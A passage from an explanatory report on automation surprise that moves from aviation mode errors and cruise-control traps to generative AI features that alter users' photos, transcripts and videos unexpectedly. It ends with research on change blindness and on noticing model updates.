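   |  driver presses the gas pedal   |  car slows to 40 mph
   v                                 |  (automatic change)
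OVERRIDDEN (driver controls the speed, 40 mph still set)
```

"Ready" and "overridden" look identical to the driver. In both, the cruise control switch is on, the driver's foot controls the speed, and the car in this incident had no light to show whether the system was engaged. But releasing the gas pedal at 60 mph has different results:

| State | What the driver sees | What happens after releasing the pedal |
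|---|---|---|
| Ready | Switch on | The car keeps slowing down |
| Overridden | Switch on | The car slows to 40 mph, then the cruise control takes over |

Degani's idea of the situation merged these two states into one, in which the driver was simply driving the car. The general condition for this kind of trap is that two states A and B satisfy:

display(A) = display(B), but result(A, action) ≠ result(B, action)

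Andre and Degani point out that a driver who knows every rule in the cruise control diagram still needs to know which state the car is in, and nothing in the car shows it. The driver could remember, but Andre and Degani deliberately rule this out because they think a display should make it unnecessary. Their standard is reasonable after ten miles, though demanding for something the driver did a minute ago.

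A designer can use this method to find such traps on paper, but it cannot find every cause of surprise. The Bangalore aircraft had a mode display, so the two states probably looked different, but the pilot apparently wasn't watching for a change. Operators need a display that distinguishes the states so they don't have to rely on memory, but they also have to notice the display and understand it.

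### Knowledge, feedback or too many modes?

Researchers have blamed surprises on what pilots know, on what the displays show them and on the number of modes they have to manage.

Mauro, Loukopoulou and Trippe, in *Understanding Pilots' Explanations of Automation Surprises*, tested pilots' knowledge by asking them to explain five events in which automation had worked as designed but surprised a crew. They analysed 178 questionnaires, and each pilot answered three of the five questions. The share who gave only acceptable explanations varied widely:

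| Event | Acceptable explanations |
|---|---|
| The aircraft overshoots the radio beam that lines it up with the runway | 83% |
| The aircraft ignores a new altitude because it is already levelling off at the old one | 49% |
| The aircraft does not turn immediately after takeoff | 48% |
| The aircraft does not follow a change of runway | 29% |
| The aircraft misses an altitude limit during a programmed descent | 21% |

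Neither flying experience nor the source of a pilot's training predicted success. Some pilots may have done badly because a question did not apply to their aircraft. But the low scores reflect poor feedback as well as poor knowledge, judging by which events were easiest and hardest. In the easiest event, a pilot flying by hand would also overshoot after the sharp turn. The two hardest depend on calculations that the computer does not show the crew.

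In *The "Problem" of Automation* (1989, published in the Royal Society's journal in 1990), Norman argues that the fault lies in missing feedback, not in automation itself. In one of Norman's cases, a China Airlines 747 slowly lost power in one engine in 1985. The autopilot compensated until it reached its limit, and the aircraft then rolled and dived 31,500 feet before the crew regained control. In another, the autopilot compensated for a fuel leak by gradually turning the control wheel. The pilots noticed the wheel's position only after the flight engineer spotted an odd fuel reading.

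Norman then imagines that the captain had handed control to the first officer instead of the autopilot. The captain would still not be flying, but the first officer would probably have remarked on having to correct the steering more and more, and the crew would have started looking for the cause. Norman concludes that automation causes trouble when it compensates for a problem without drawing the crew's attention to it.

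A third case involved no automation. In 1979, a commuter plane crashed on Cape Cod after its captain became incapacitated, possibly by a heart attack. The first officer did not notice because the captain rarely answered anyway. Norman uses the crash to show that poor feedback can be dangerous even without automation. But it also weakens the comparison with the imaginary first officer, because it shows that human colleagues do not always speak up.

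Norman acknowledged that the information was available in the autopilot cases, since anyone could have seen the control wheel turning. Displaying more information is therefore not enough, and too many alarms create other problems. He wanted automation to give continual, natural feedback, as a good crew member does, but admitted that nobody yet knew how to build it.

Another possible cause is excessive trust. Norman later wrote that automation is most dangerous when it is "mostly there", because the people supervising it become complacent. De Boer and Dekker argue against this explanation because 59% of the Dutch pilots reported no loss of trust in the automation after their most recent surprise, whereas the complacency theory predicts a considerable loss. De Boer and Dekker also say that pilots blamed excessive trust less often (12%) than lack of knowledge about the aircraft (19%).

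But the two percentages do not seem comparable. The 12% is 38 of the 315 causes that pilots named, while the 19% appears to be a share of the 180 surprises. Excessive trust would account for 21% of surprises, making it about as common as lack of knowledge. The most frequent answer, at 63%, was a system malfunction. De Boer and Dekker treat this as a sign that the pilots misunderstood the system, because aircraft systems rarely fail. That is plausible, but the survey did not test it.

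The evidence supports more than one explanation. Pilots who forgot the automatic throttle gave their answers before takeoff, so a missed change on the display cannot explain the omission. Degani's mistake had a different cause. The cruise control had only a handful of modes, and better knowledge of its rules would not have revealed which state it was in. Having many modes makes both problems worse because pilots have more to learn and monitor. Sarter and Woods point out that poor feedback also harms knowledge over time, because pilots who never see why the system acted as it did cannot correct their ideas about it.

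### Which remedies worked

Mauro argues in *Detecting and Mitigating Automation Surprise* that no single remedy can succeed because poor mental models and poor information need different solutions. Aviation has tried or proposed several remedies, but few have good evidence that they reduce surprises.

Highlighting mode changes has some of the clearest test results, and they are disappointing. As noted above, pilots missed 30–40% of the changes that Boeing marked with a green box. US regulators nevertheless recommended boxing and flashing new modes for about ten seconds when they updated their rules in 2006. They also suggested sounding an alert when an autopilot has to compensate for an unusual condition for a long time, giving uneven fuel and uneven engine thrust as examples. This closely matches what Norman had asked for after the fuel leak and the China Airlines dive. Rosenkrans reports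 the new guidance but no measurements of its effect. (Experiments on mode indicators, covered later, test this kind of signal more directly.)

Experience helps with some mistakes. In the Sarter and Woods simulator experiment, five of the six trainees entered a new target but forgot to activate a mode to pursue it at least once, compared with two of the 14 experienced pilots. But in the study by Mauro and colleagues, experience made no difference to pilots' explanations. Experience seems to teach pilots how to operate the system, but not necessarily how it behaves in rare situations. Mauro and colleagues want training to cover what each mode controls, which data it uses, what target it pursues and what it does when it reaches or misses that target. This sounds sensible, but their study did not test such training.

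Airlines also rely on procedures, such as having pilots read the mode display regularly and call out every change. These procedures address the finding that pilots seldom look at the modes, but add work during the busiest parts of a flight. Fewer last-minute instructions from air traffic control during approaches might also prevent some errors. Trippe and Mauro traced 140 surprises to pilots' errors in operating the automation, and in 73 of them the pilots were trying to follow an instruction from air traffic control.

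Designers can also look for problems before pilots encounter them. A team from NASA and the avionics company Rockwell Collins used software to explore the possible combinations of modes and inputs in a simplified model of a regional jet's guidance system. Their analysis was only partial, but they found hidden modes, pilot inputs that the system ignored and missing feedback about the current mode. This shows that formal analysis can find design faults, but not how many pilot errors fixing them would prevent.

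Boeing's researchers went further and proposed a new system with only seven modes. Its labels would describe what the aircraft is doing in plain words, such as "CLIMB" or "LEFT TURN", so pilots would not have to memorise the rules behind each mode. Rosenkrans says the design was presented at conferences but gives no results from tests with pilots. Mauro and colleagues doubt that designers can make the automation itself much simpler, because it has to handle a complicated environment, but they accept that better displays could make it easier to use.

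Pilots do not always have to switch the automation off to recover from a surprise. In the 200 cases where Trippe and Mauro could determine how crews recovered, the pilots took manual control in 90 and used some form of automation in the other 110.

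## Why do users of familiar software expect the wrong changes?

People who crop a photo, order a transcript or upload a video may not know that a model will alter their work, whereas pilots who misread a mode at least know that they are flying with automation. In some documented cases, a command had begun to generate content but kept its old name, or a tool appeared only to copy its input. In others, a service altered work without any command, or one person ran the tool and another relied on the result. Some cases fit more than one description.

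### Old commands that now generate

In January 2024 the Australian broadcaster Nine News illustrated a story about duck hunting with an altered photo of Georgie Purcell, a member of Victoria's state parliament. Purcell wore a dress in the original, but the broadcast version gave her a separate top and skirt, a bare midriff and larger breasts. She posted the two pictures together, according to the BBC's *Georgie Purcell*. Nine's news director, Hugh Nailon, apologised and said that the graphics department had found the image online and resized it, and that "automation by Photoshop" had then produced an image inconsistent with the original.

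Nine later said the feature was Generative Expand, which fills an enlarged frame with new content. Someone had used it to extend the picture downwards, according to an Australian Broadcasting Corporation report copied into *News station blames Photoshop for sexist edit of female politician in Australia*, a thread on Adobe's community forum.

Adobe, which makes Photoshop, replied that any changes "would have required human intervention and approval." The New Daily's *Adobe casts doubt on Nine's photo-editing excuse* (2024) presented this as a challenge to Nine's story, but the two statements are compatible, as the news site Crikey argued. A person can drag the frame and accept the result while the model generates the midriff. Adobe's reply rules out the picture changing without human involvement, which Nine had not alleged, but it doesn't establish what the user believed.

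Nine's account explains the midriff better than it does the enlarged bust. A Crikey reader who knows the software objected that the feature only creates content in the blank part of the canvas and along the seam, so it should not have reshaped anything further up. None of the reports settles this.

Crikey's reporter tested whether a plain resize could have changed the clothes by installing a fresh copy of Photoshop and extending photos of six Australian politicians downwards, with the text prompt left blank. The three men always got suits, jeans or other full-length trousers. All three women, including Purcell, got more revealing clothes in at least some of the results, and only one photo of a woman produced trousers. The reporter called the test "far from scientific", since it involved few people, few attempts and rather different photos, but it shows that the feature can add revealing clothes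 without anyone asking for them.

The crop of the starting photo also affects what Photoshop adds. Thomson (2024), in *Nine was slammed for 'AI editing' a Victorian MP's dress*, shows that Photoshop continues the dress when the frame ends around Purcell's hips. With a tighter crop, it has to generate more of the image, and the results vary. Crikey's reporter used a cropped picture that appeared to be the one Nine had started from. If it was, whoever extended it may never have seen the lower half of the dress, and would have had nothing to compare the generated skirt with.

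A similar thing happened to Elizabeth Laraki, a designer, in October 2024. A conference organiser needed a vertical version of her profile picture for an advertisement and extended it with an AI tool. The tool generated a lower part that showed an unbuttoned blouse and a hint of underwear, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 820*. When Laraki saw the advertisement, she briefly doubted her own memory and wondered whether her bra had always been showing in the photo, then opened the original to check. The organisers quickly apologised and withdrew the picture.

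The word "Remove" gives users even less reason to expect new content than resizing or extending, which at least suggest that a picture will get bigger. In January 2025 the photographer Matthew Raifman used Generative Remove in Lightroom, Adobe's photo organiser and editor, on a reflection in a picture of a gull over water. The first of its three suggestions replaced the reflection with a Bitcoin logo. Raifman sent a screen recording to the photography site PetaPixel, whose *Adobe's Generative AI Jumps The Shark, Adds Bitcoin to Bird Photo* reports that the other two were usable.

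When PetaPixel asked about its trouble with these tools, Adobe pointed to a guide that tells users to select the whole object, including its shadow and reflection. Otherwise, the model may rebuild the object from what remains. If a user selects a person but misses the feet, the model may generate a new person to fit them. PetaPixel's writer replied that an editor who selects something to remove never wants a new version of it, and that the tools sometimes added things even when the selection was complete.

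Both describe the same gap between what users expect and what the model does. To the user, "remove" means taking something away and showing what would be behind it. The model has to fill the hole with something plausible, which is sometimes another object. Raifman noticed the unrequested coin immediately but might have missed a less absurd object, such as an extra buoy on the water.

### The crop tool as a mode problem

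Photoshop's crop tool is a clear example of one gesture with two kinds of result. An Adobe tutorial introduces Generative Expand as an option of "the familiar Crop Tool". When the user drags a corner of the frame past the edge of the picture, the Fill menu in the bar at the top of the window determines what happens.

| Fill setting | Dragging inward | Dragging outward |
|---|---|---|
| Background | Trims the picture | Adds a margin in a plain colour |
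| Transparent | Trims the picture | Adds an empty margin |
| Content-Aware | Trims the picture | Fills the margin with material based on the existing picture |
| Generative Expand | Trims the picture | Lets a model fill the margin with new content |

Phlearn, a site that teaches Photoshop, tells learners that "this single dropdown is the whole difference" between transparent pixels and invented scenery. The middle column shows why people forget about it. The setting makes no difference when trimming a photo, so someone who only trims can use the tool for years and have no reason to look at it until they need to enlarge the frame.

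Adobe's documentation splits the tool in the same way. Its help page on cropping, last updated in February 2026, only describes trimming an image by dragging the handles and pressing Enter, and doesn't mention the Fill menu. A separate page, *Explore beyond the canvas with Generative Expand*, starts with the same tool but describes dragging the handles outward. Someone who read only the cropping page wouldn't learn that the tool can also expand an image with generated content.

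Straightening a tilted photo can also produce a change the user didn't expect. JNDGroup (2023) started a forum thread titled *Can I turn off Auto-Generating Fill when using Crop tool?* after wanting only some extra space around customers' logos. Another user in the thread complained that rotating a picture to level the horizon no longer cut off the corners. Instead, the picture grew and Photoshop offered to fill the gaps. A volunteer expert told this user to change the Fill setting and not to blame the software for following it. The expert described the software correctly, but the same could be said of nearly every mode error, because the machine always follows the mode it is in.

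The rules for when the setting persists have also changed. In September 2024, another expert explained in a reply to davidd89 (2024), *What happened to the crop tool?*, that the tool's options were "sticky", meaning they carried over from one document to the next until someone reset them. A choice made for one picture last month could therefore apply to today's crop. Around the same time, an update began returning the setting to a blank fill. One user wrote in *Generative Expand VS Transparent Expand Defaults* (2024) that after installing version 26.0.0, the choice no longer lasted even within a session.

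This produced mode errors in the other direction. People who wanted generated scenery kept getting white borders. In the thread *Add option to set different type of Fill as a default* (Frank_B, 2024), one of them wrote "I keep pressing Generate" and described forgetting to switch the setting when focused on work. An Adobe product manager replied that the tool was "working as designed", and complaints continued into May 2025.

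These users had learned how the tool behaved, and their knowledge was right until the update. Still, the newer default seems safer, because users will notice a white border within seconds but may miss an invented skirt that looks fine. When either default will catch out some users, it makes sense for the designer to choose the one whose mistakes are easier to see.

Photoshop displays the Fill setting the whole time, whereas the cruise control in Degani's car gave no sign that it was still set. A user can still overlook the Fill setting, as pilots overlook the labels on their displays.

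Photoshop also gives several signs after the drag that the new material is generated. If the generative setting is active, a bar appears with a box for an optional text prompt and a "Generate" button (Pattie-F, 2023, *Use Generative expand to extend and complete your image*). The user then waits a few seconds, chooses among three versions, and finds the new material on a separate layer labelled "Generative Expand". Hiding that layer brings back the blank margin. In the web version of Photoshop, the user chooses to generate in a separate step after the drag, according to Adobe's *Expand images with generative AI*.

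It is hard to go through all that without realizing that the software has made something up. The person at Nine probably knew that the lower part of the picture was new, but may have misjudged how much a fill can differ from what was really there. A user who thinks the feature recovers what lay outside the frame will treat a plausible result as an accurate one. Mode awareness would not correct this belief, because the user already knows which mode the software is in.

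The forum threads are weak evidence of how often this happens, because people post when they notice something that annoys them. Someone who accepted an invented margin without checking it would have had no reason to post.

### Tools that look like copiers

Some tools appear to only convert content from one form to another. A transcription program turns speech into text, and a scanner turns paper into a file. Users expect these tools to produce errors such as misheard words and blurred letters, but not to add new sentences.

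Whisper, a speech recognition model that OpenAI released in 2022, sometimes adds sentences to its transcripts. For *Careless Whisper* (2024), Koenecke, Choi and colleagues ran 13,140 short recordings through it in 2023. The recordings came from archived interviews with people who have aphasia, a disorder that affects speech and language, and with a comparison group without it. About 1% of the transcripts contained whole phrases or sentences that nobody had spoken. One speaker described a boy who was going to take an umbrella, and Whisper added a "terror knife" and several killings.

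The researchers judged 38% of the invented passages to be harmful, for instance because they described violence or made up a relationship between people. Invented passages were somewhat more common for speakers with aphasia (1.7%) than for those without it (1.2%), and in recordings with longer silences. Whisper's design helps explain the link with silence. It generates text token by token, as a chatbot does, guided by the audio. During a pause, it has little speech to guide it but can still produce a likely next sentence.

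Unlike most of the figures here, the 1% figure has a denominator, but it should not serve as a current error rate. When Koenecke and colleagues retested the problem recordings in December 2023, most no longer produced invented text, and OpenAI has since released other transcription models that it describes as more accurate. The recordings were also harder to transcribe than ordinary dictation.

However, older versions can stay in use inside other products. Burke and Schellmann (2024) of the Associated Press reported that more than 30,000 clinicians used Nabla's medical note-taking tool, which builds on Whisper. Nabla said that it erased the original audio for data safety and that clinicians had to edit and approve the notes. Without the recording, a clinician can check a note only against memory. A fluent sentence about a symptom the patient never mentioned would be much harder to catch than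 a misspelt drug name.

A scanner can cause the same problem without generative AI. In 2013 David Kriesel, a German computer scientist, scanned a building plan on a Xerox WorkCentre, an office copier and scanner. The plan gave the areas of three rooms as 14.13, 21.11 and 17.42 square metres, but the scan showed 14.13 for all three. Kriesel noticed the error because the largest room could not have the same area as the smallest.

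The cause was a compression method that saves space by storing repeated shapes only once:

1. The software cuts the page into small patches, roughly one for each character.
2. It looks for patches that resemble each other.
3. It keeps one patch from each group and reuses it wherever a similar one appeared.

If the software wrongly groups a 6 with an 8, it prints a sharp 8 where the 6 used to be. Ordinary compression makes a doubtful digit blurry, so readers can see that it may be wrong, but this method gives them no such warning.

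Xerox had disclosed the risk on the machine's settings page, which warned of possible "character substitution errors" at the normal quality level. Few people who scan documents in an office will ever open that page. Xerox at first advised customers to use a higher setting, but Kriesel showed that the errors could occur at that setting too, and the company acknowledged a software fault and issued a patch.

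Users in the Xerox case were misled because the machine's output looked like a faithful copy and its errors looked like data. Both conditions can occur without a generative model, but generative models make them far more common because developers train these models to produce fluent text and realistic images.

### Changes that nobody commanded

In the cases so far, someone pressed a button, but in 2025 YouTube altered videos whose makers had only uploaded them. Rick Beato, who makes videos about music, noticed that his hair looked odd in a recent video and that he almost seemed to be wearing make-up. Rhett Shull, another musician, compared his short videos on YouTube and Instagram and found that the YouTube versions looked smoother and over-sharpened. Germain (2025) reported both cases for the BBC in *YouTube secretly used AI to edit people's videos*.

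YouTube had not announced the processing. After the complaints, its creator liaison, Rene Ritchie, confirmed an experiment on some Shorts, YouTube's short vertical videos. He said it used "traditional machine learning" to remove blur and noise and improve clarity, and involved no generative AI or upscaling. He compared it to what a modern phone does when it records a video. Critics replied that machine learning is a form of AI, and that phone owners choose their phone and its settings, while the creators had not chosen this processing.

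It is hard to say whether YouTube's processing was generative, because it falls near the border between adjusting pixels and producing new ones. Removing noise can be as simple as averaging neighbouring pixels, but a trained network that sharpens a blurred face has to add detail that the recording lacks, using patterns from other footage. Without a technical description from YouTube, an outsider cannot tell how much detail its system added.

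The label makes little difference to what the creators believed. They thought the published video matched the file they had uploaded, apart from the usual compression. "No generative AI" described the technology but didn't address their complaint that a face looked different and nobody had mentioned it. YouTube later said it was working on a way to opt out.

By 2026, users of other services had made similar complaints. *From Tinder and Reddit to Amazon* (Foley, 2026) describes users who objected that these platforms had generated or edited photos without their consent. The article's lead picture includes a text box with the words "we enhanced your photo". If a platform informs people this way, they learn that something changed only after it has happened, and they don't learn what changed. These complaints show that some users were surprised, but not what each system did to a given picture.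 A person who dislikes how they look in a photo may blame AI for an ordinary filter.

When a user uploads a file without giving a command, anything the service does beyond storing and delivering it is unrequested, unless the user agreed to it in the settings or terms. The user also has no natural moment to check for changes, since they considered the work finished before the upload.

### When one person edits and another relies on the result

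Rhiannon Morgan has epidermolytic ichthyosis, a rare genetic condition that makes the skin grow too quickly and blister. In October 2026 she described finding a photo of herself in a workplace newsletter. Her skin looked smooth, and the redness and the hard skin on her hands were gone. She remembered thinking, "I don't know who that person is," according to Tech Times UK's *'I Don't Know Who That Person Is'* (2026).

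Someone had reportedly used AI to rearrange the newsletter's images, not to retouch anybody. The design platform Canva said it "does not automatically retouch photos" and was looking into the case. Nobody has confirmed the cause. A tool that redrew the whole layout could have smoothed the skin as a side effect, as ChatGPT redrew the drug packages in Westbrook. A colleague might also have applied a retouching filter on purpose, or the photo might have been altered before it reached the newsletter. Canva's statement, if accurate, rules out only an automatic retouch by its software.

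BBC Wales separately asked five AI tools to "make this person normal", using photos of people with visible differences such as scars. In the first test, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok removed the differences and left clothing and hair unchanged, while Claude and Meta AI refused. Gemini refused to edit a second photo. These tests show what some models do when a user asks for such a change, so they cannot explain a newsletter in which reportedly nobody asked for one.

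Whatever the cause, Morgan's colleagues were in a weaker position than the person who made the newsletter. That person knew that software had handled the pictures and presumably still had the files. Readers had only the result, and would naturally take it for the original photo. At Nine, too, the graphics department made the picture and other people put it on air. Purcell asked why none of the newsroom's staff had noticed. Perhaps each of them assumed the picture had arrived that way.

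The person who runs the tool can therefore understand what it changed while everyone who later sees the result is mistaken. Even if the conference organiser had known that the bottom third of Laraki's picture was invented, the people who approved the advertisement would still have believed they were looking at a photograph of her unless the organiser had told them.

In these three cases, the person in the picture objected to it. Such people can spot changes more easily than any editor because they know what they wore and what their own skin looks like. They also have a reason to complain in public. A tool that changes a stranger's sleeve or the pattern on a curtain is unlikely to produce a news story, so the known incidents are skewed towards faces, bodies and well-known people. Crikey puts the number of Photoshop users at up to 33 million, and a handful of incidents among so many people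 is not enough to estimate how often such changes happen.

### How many people know that a product contains AI

Surveys suggest that many people do not recognise AI in things they use every day, although none of the following asked about editing tools.

The Pew Research Center questioned 11,004 American adults in December 2022 about six everyday uses of AI, such as product recommendations and customer service chatbots. Only 30% identified all six correctly, and about half knew that email services use AI to filter spam. Two years later, Gallup and the nonprofit Telescope found that 99% of Americans had used at least one of six common kinds of product with AI features in the previous week, including weather apps and online shops, but 64% did not realise they were using AI. In a 2024 Ipsos survey of 32 countries, 67% of respondents said they had a good understanding of what AI is, but only 52%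 said they knew which products and services use it.

These results are two to four years old, and chatbots have become far more familiar since. They also concern systems that rank, predict or filter, which most people would not call AI in conversation. Someone who doesn't identify a spam filter as AI may still know that Photoshop can generate pictures.

Even if users knew that a product contained AI, they would learn little from it, because nearly every large photo or writing program now does. To predict the result of a crop, a user has to know whether the crop command will call a model under its current settings. The surveys are useful mainly because they show that designers can't safely assume people have the general idea and need only the details.

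### How far the aviation comparison holds

*Ironies of Generative AI* (Simkute, Tankelevitch and colleagues, 2024) already compares generative AI with cockpits. It applies decades of research on automation to tools such as GitHub Copilot, which suggests code to programmers. The title refers to the "ironies of automation", the observation that the more advanced an automatic system becomes, the more may depend on the person supervising it. Simkute and colleagues argue that generative AI moves people from producing work to evaluating it, which is more passive, so they understand the work less well and find its errors harder to see. In a study they cite, one programmer missed an error at first and attributed this to not having written the code.

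In another study they review, programmers using Copilot failed to complete their tasks more often than programmers using conventional autocomplete, and those who finished were no faster. Both the software and people's habits have changed a great deal since then. The general argument depends less than this result does on how good the models are, because even when a tool rarely makes errors, someone still has to find them, and that person gets less practice at it.

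*Ironies of Generative AI* is mainly about lost productivity, and the programmers it describes knew that a model had written the code in front of them. The users in this section have also gone from producing work to reviewing it, but without realizing it. Someone who drags a crop handle thinks they are making a picture, when their role is now to review one that a model made. A programmer who distrusts a suggestion can slow down and read it, but someone cropping a picture sees only the result of their own action and doesn't know there is a suggestion to check.

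Several findings from aviation apply well here. A system's state can be easy to miss, as with the Fill menu, or hidden, as with YouTube's processing. An update that resets a menu resembles the indirect mode changes that surprised pilots, because the setting changes without the user doing anything. Feedback is weak because the output looks finished whether or not it is faithful. People also tend to discover the problem from its outcome, as Kriesel did from an impossible room and Purcell did from the evening news.

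Users of familiar software also differ from pilots in their training. Airlines train pilots on each type of aircraft and test them regularly, and still found gaps in what they knew. Nobody trains the users of a crop tool, who often learned it years ago on a version that could not generate anything. That experience can be worse than none, because it gives long-standing Photoshop users good reason to think they have nothing new to learn about cropping, whereas a trainee pilot knows there is something to learn.

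A cockpit also has a fixed list of modes, sometimes around 25 of them, and a manual describes each one. Generative software has no equivalent list, partly because its makers replace the underlying models. In February 2026, Adobe fixed a fault that had kept some upgraded copies of Photoshop on an older model, according to *Photoshop 27.3.1 Introduces Updates Default Generative Model to Firefly Fill & Expand* (Adobe, 2026). Until then, two people who saw the same buttons could have been using different models. Since May 2026, users of the Remove tool have also been able to download a model of about 4 gigabytes and run removals on their own computers, according to *Release Notes* (CShubert, 2026).

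Output varies even with the same model and setting. An autopilot in open descent reduces the engines to idle every time, so a pilot who learns the rule can predict the result. Generative Expand produces three different pictures for one drag and three more if the user asks again. Users can learn from experience that it usually does well with sky and grass, but not what it will add below the waist in the next photo of a person they extend. This makes a complete mental model, the goal of much of the aviation research, less realistic here. At most, users can learn which parts of the output are likely to be made up, so they know where to check.

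Finally, monitoring is part of a pilot's job, and pilots have help from a second pilot and from a controller on the ground who may notice if the aircraft strays. Most people who edit a photo or a letter have no such duty, and would reasonably ask why they should inspect the whole picture after extending one edge. Newsrooms, clinics and police forces are more like pilots, because they answer to others for the accuracy of what they publish or record. A news editor can require someone to compare each altered picture with its source before broadcast. That check would probably have caught the error with Purcell's skirt, if the newsroom had an uncropped source.

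## Why do people overlook changes they could see?

People can look at two versions of a photograph in turn, know that something differs, and still take ten seconds or more to find it. Psychologists call this change blindness, the failure to notice a visible difference between two views when nothing draws attention to it. They discovered it long before generative AI, but it helps explain why someone who asks an AI to edit a picture can miss a change even when comparing the result with the original.

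### Searching for a change in a flickering picture

Rensink, O'Regan and Clark (1997) reported the best-known experiments in *To See or Not to See*. They altered one thing in each of 48 colour photographs of real scenes, so that an object changed colour, moved or disappeared. A screen alternated between the original and the altered version, with a blank grey field for 80 milliseconds between images, until the viewer spotted the change or a minute ran out. Viewers knew that something would change and had practised on six examples.

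Five other people had described each scene beforehand. The researchers classed an object as central if at least three of them mentioned it and as marginal if none did.

| What changed | Blank between images? | Average time to find it |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal object | Yes | 10.9 seconds |
| Central object | Yes | 4.7 seconds |
| Either kind | No | 0.9 seconds |

Some changes took 50 seconds to find, although they were obvious once seen. Changes to marginal objects took longer to find even though they covered about 20% more of the picture on average, so size doesn't explain the delay. Only ten people took part in each experiment, but the gap between one second and ten is far too large to be due to chance.

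Rensink and colleagues explain the results in terms of attention. When one object changes and everything else stays the same, the change produces a brief motion signal that automatically draws the viewer's attention to that spot. A blank makes the whole screen flicker, so the object's signal gets lost among signals from the rest of it. The viewer then has to search the scene piece by piece and tends to start with whatever seems important.

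They also tested whether viewers had too little time to memorise each image, and whether the flicker made objects hard to see. More than doubling the uninterrupted viewing time, from 240 to 560 milliseconds, made little difference. Viewers found the changing object much faster when a word on the screen named it in advance, so they could see it despite the flicker and had only needed to know where to look.

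A blank screen is one of many interruptions that have this effect. *Change blindness in the absence of a visual disruption* (Simons, Franconeri and Reimer, 2000) lists eye movements, blinks and film cuts among the others. A few shapes that flash elsewhere in the picture as the change happens can have the same effect, even though they don't cover the change.

In their own experiment, objects faded in or out over 12 seconds without interruption, and viewers who were watching for the changes located 64% of them. Another group saw the same changes with a blank between the two pictures and located 57%, a difference that could be due to chance. When one picture instantly replaced the other, viewers located 97%. So people can miss a change that happens slowly enough, even when they are watching for it the whole time.

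### Why people expect to notice

Most people don't realize how often they miss changes, a form of overconfidence that researchers call "change blindness blindness". In 2000, Levin and colleagues described some changes from earlier experiments and asked people whether they would have noticed them. The predicted success rate was 83%, but only 11% of the viewers in the original experiments had noticed (Beck, Levin and Angelone, 2007, *Change blindness blindness*).

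Beck and colleagues then looked for its cause. They photographed desks, tables and living rooms with 4 to 11 objects in view, and replaced one object with another while the picture disappeared for a fifth of a second. Some students knew a change was coming. Another 102 were searching for a pair of eyeglasses that wasn't in the picture, and learned only afterwards that an object had changed. Two other groups saw the changes marked with arrows and predicted whether they would have noticed them.

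| Situation | Changes noticed | Changes people predicted they would notice |
|---|---|---|
| Looking for a change | 78% | 71% |
| Not expecting a change | 38% | 68% |

People judged their ability fairly well when they imagined looking for a change, but they wrongly thought they would do almost as well without looking for one. The students who searched for eyeglasses had to inspect every object on the desk or table, and most still couldn't name the one that had changed. The share who noticed the change fell from 65% with four objects to 9% with ten. In a second experiment, explaining the eyeglasses task to new students did not lower their predictions.

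A user who checks whether a tool carried out a request is in much the same position as those students. The Westbrook officer presumably looked at the photograph to see whether the police patch had come out well, and so wasn't checking the drug packages for changes. Overconfidence makes this worse, because someone who expects to notice any damage has little reason to open the original and is likely to assume the rest of the picture is intact if nothing looks wrong.

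### What a generative edit takes away

When someone pastes a logo into a photograph by hand, the logo appears while the rest of the picture stays still. If a bottle on the other side of the table vanished at the same moment, they would probably notice the sudden change.

A tool that redraws the whole picture usually removes this cue. The user types a request, waits several seconds and then sees a new picture, which in a chatbot may appear below the original instead of in its place. The user's eyes have moved, the view has been interrupted, and the whole new picture appears at once, so no part stands out as the one that changed. The same problem occurs when a rewritten paragraph replaces the old one.

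People can also spot a change because the result looks wrong, as commenters did with the garbled lettering in Westbrook. Developers train generative models to avoid such oddities, so better models leave fewer clues. Simons and colleagues made their altered photographs plausible so that nobody could find the change by looking for something strange.

A request directs the user's attention to the part they asked to change. Someone who asked for a new hair colour will look at the hair and pay little attention to whatever the model did to the earrings, even if they would normally care about it.

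Some generative edits keep more of these cues. If a tool fills a small marked area and swaps the result in instantly, without moving or redrawing anything else, the change is as easy to see as one made by hand. Users are most likely to miss changes when they mark nothing and the model redraws everything.

These conclusions extend the laboratory findings to a situation the researchers did not test. People should notice changes more easily in a photograph they took, because they know it better than a student knows a stranger's living room after seeing it for two seconds, and they can study the result for as long as they like. But viewers in the flicker experiments saw the original again about once a second, while someone who edits a picture may never look at the original again, which would make changes harder to notice.

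### Comparing texts

Readers can't rely on motion to find a difference between two texts, because they have to read one and then the other. In *What's the Difference?*, Hedderich, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested how well people find differences in AI output. They asked 50 people from the United States and Britain to compare two groups of ten texts written by a language model. Each text was about 30 words or fewer.

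In one comparison, the texts described a doctor called either Li or Smith, and the doctors' gender differed between the groups. In the other, they described a harvest in Kansas or Kenya, and the crops were corn in one group and maize and beans in the other. Participants wrote down any differences they found, knowing that there might be none, one or several. In some comparisons they also saw a pattern, a set of words that software had found to be much more common in one group.

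Without a pattern, fewer than 60% of participants identified the difference in gender and only 25% identified the difference in crops. More succeeded with a pattern, especially on the crops. This is hardly surprising, because the pattern pointed to the difference they were supposed to find. The results without patterns are more informative, because these participants were actively looking and had only twenty short texts to read.

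The crops were the only systematic difference between the farm texts, yet 54% of participants reported others. A language model rarely writes the same text twice, even from the same prompt, so any two groups of texts will differ in small ways by chance. Readers apparently mistook some of these chance differences for a pattern. Careful readers can therefore miss a real change and imagine another.

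A writer checking an edit can compare the draft with the corrected version sentence by sentence, which should be easier than the experiment's task of finding a tendency across twenty texts. The experiment is closer to the problem of someone who uses the same tool every day and wants to know whether its behaviour has changed.

### Noticing that the model has changed

Such a shift can occur when a company replaces the model behind a feature. Hedderich and colleagues had two OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 Turbo and the newer GPT-4o mini, write short stories about a day in a doctor's life. More than 60% of the newer model's stories mentioned oatmeal for breakfast. In stories about a Kenyan farmer, the older model used a variety of names, but the newer one usually called the farmer Juma. Someone who read only one story would not find either detail odd. Users can see the change only by comparing many outputs,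 which most never do.

*What Lies Beneath?* (2025) examines whether users notice when the model changes in a tool for identifying faces in historical photographs. In an online experiment, crowd workers used both an older face-recognition model and an updated one that its developer had certified as more accurate. An earlier version of the paper reports that ten people also kept diaries about using the models on a historical photo platform. Participants had difficulty noticing the update, although it affected how they worked and how well they did. They also formed conflicting theories about what had changed.

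Users had no fixed result to compare, because each face recognition search involves a different face. Face recognition is not generative, but most generative features present the same problem. Someone who extends a different photograph every day can't easily tell whether an odd result comes from a new model or an awkward picture. The Photoshop users whose software was stuck on an older model in early 2026 would probably have struggled to discover this from the results alone. Ten diaries can show what kinds of mistaken theories people form, but they provide little evidence of how common those theories are.

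### Who made this picture?

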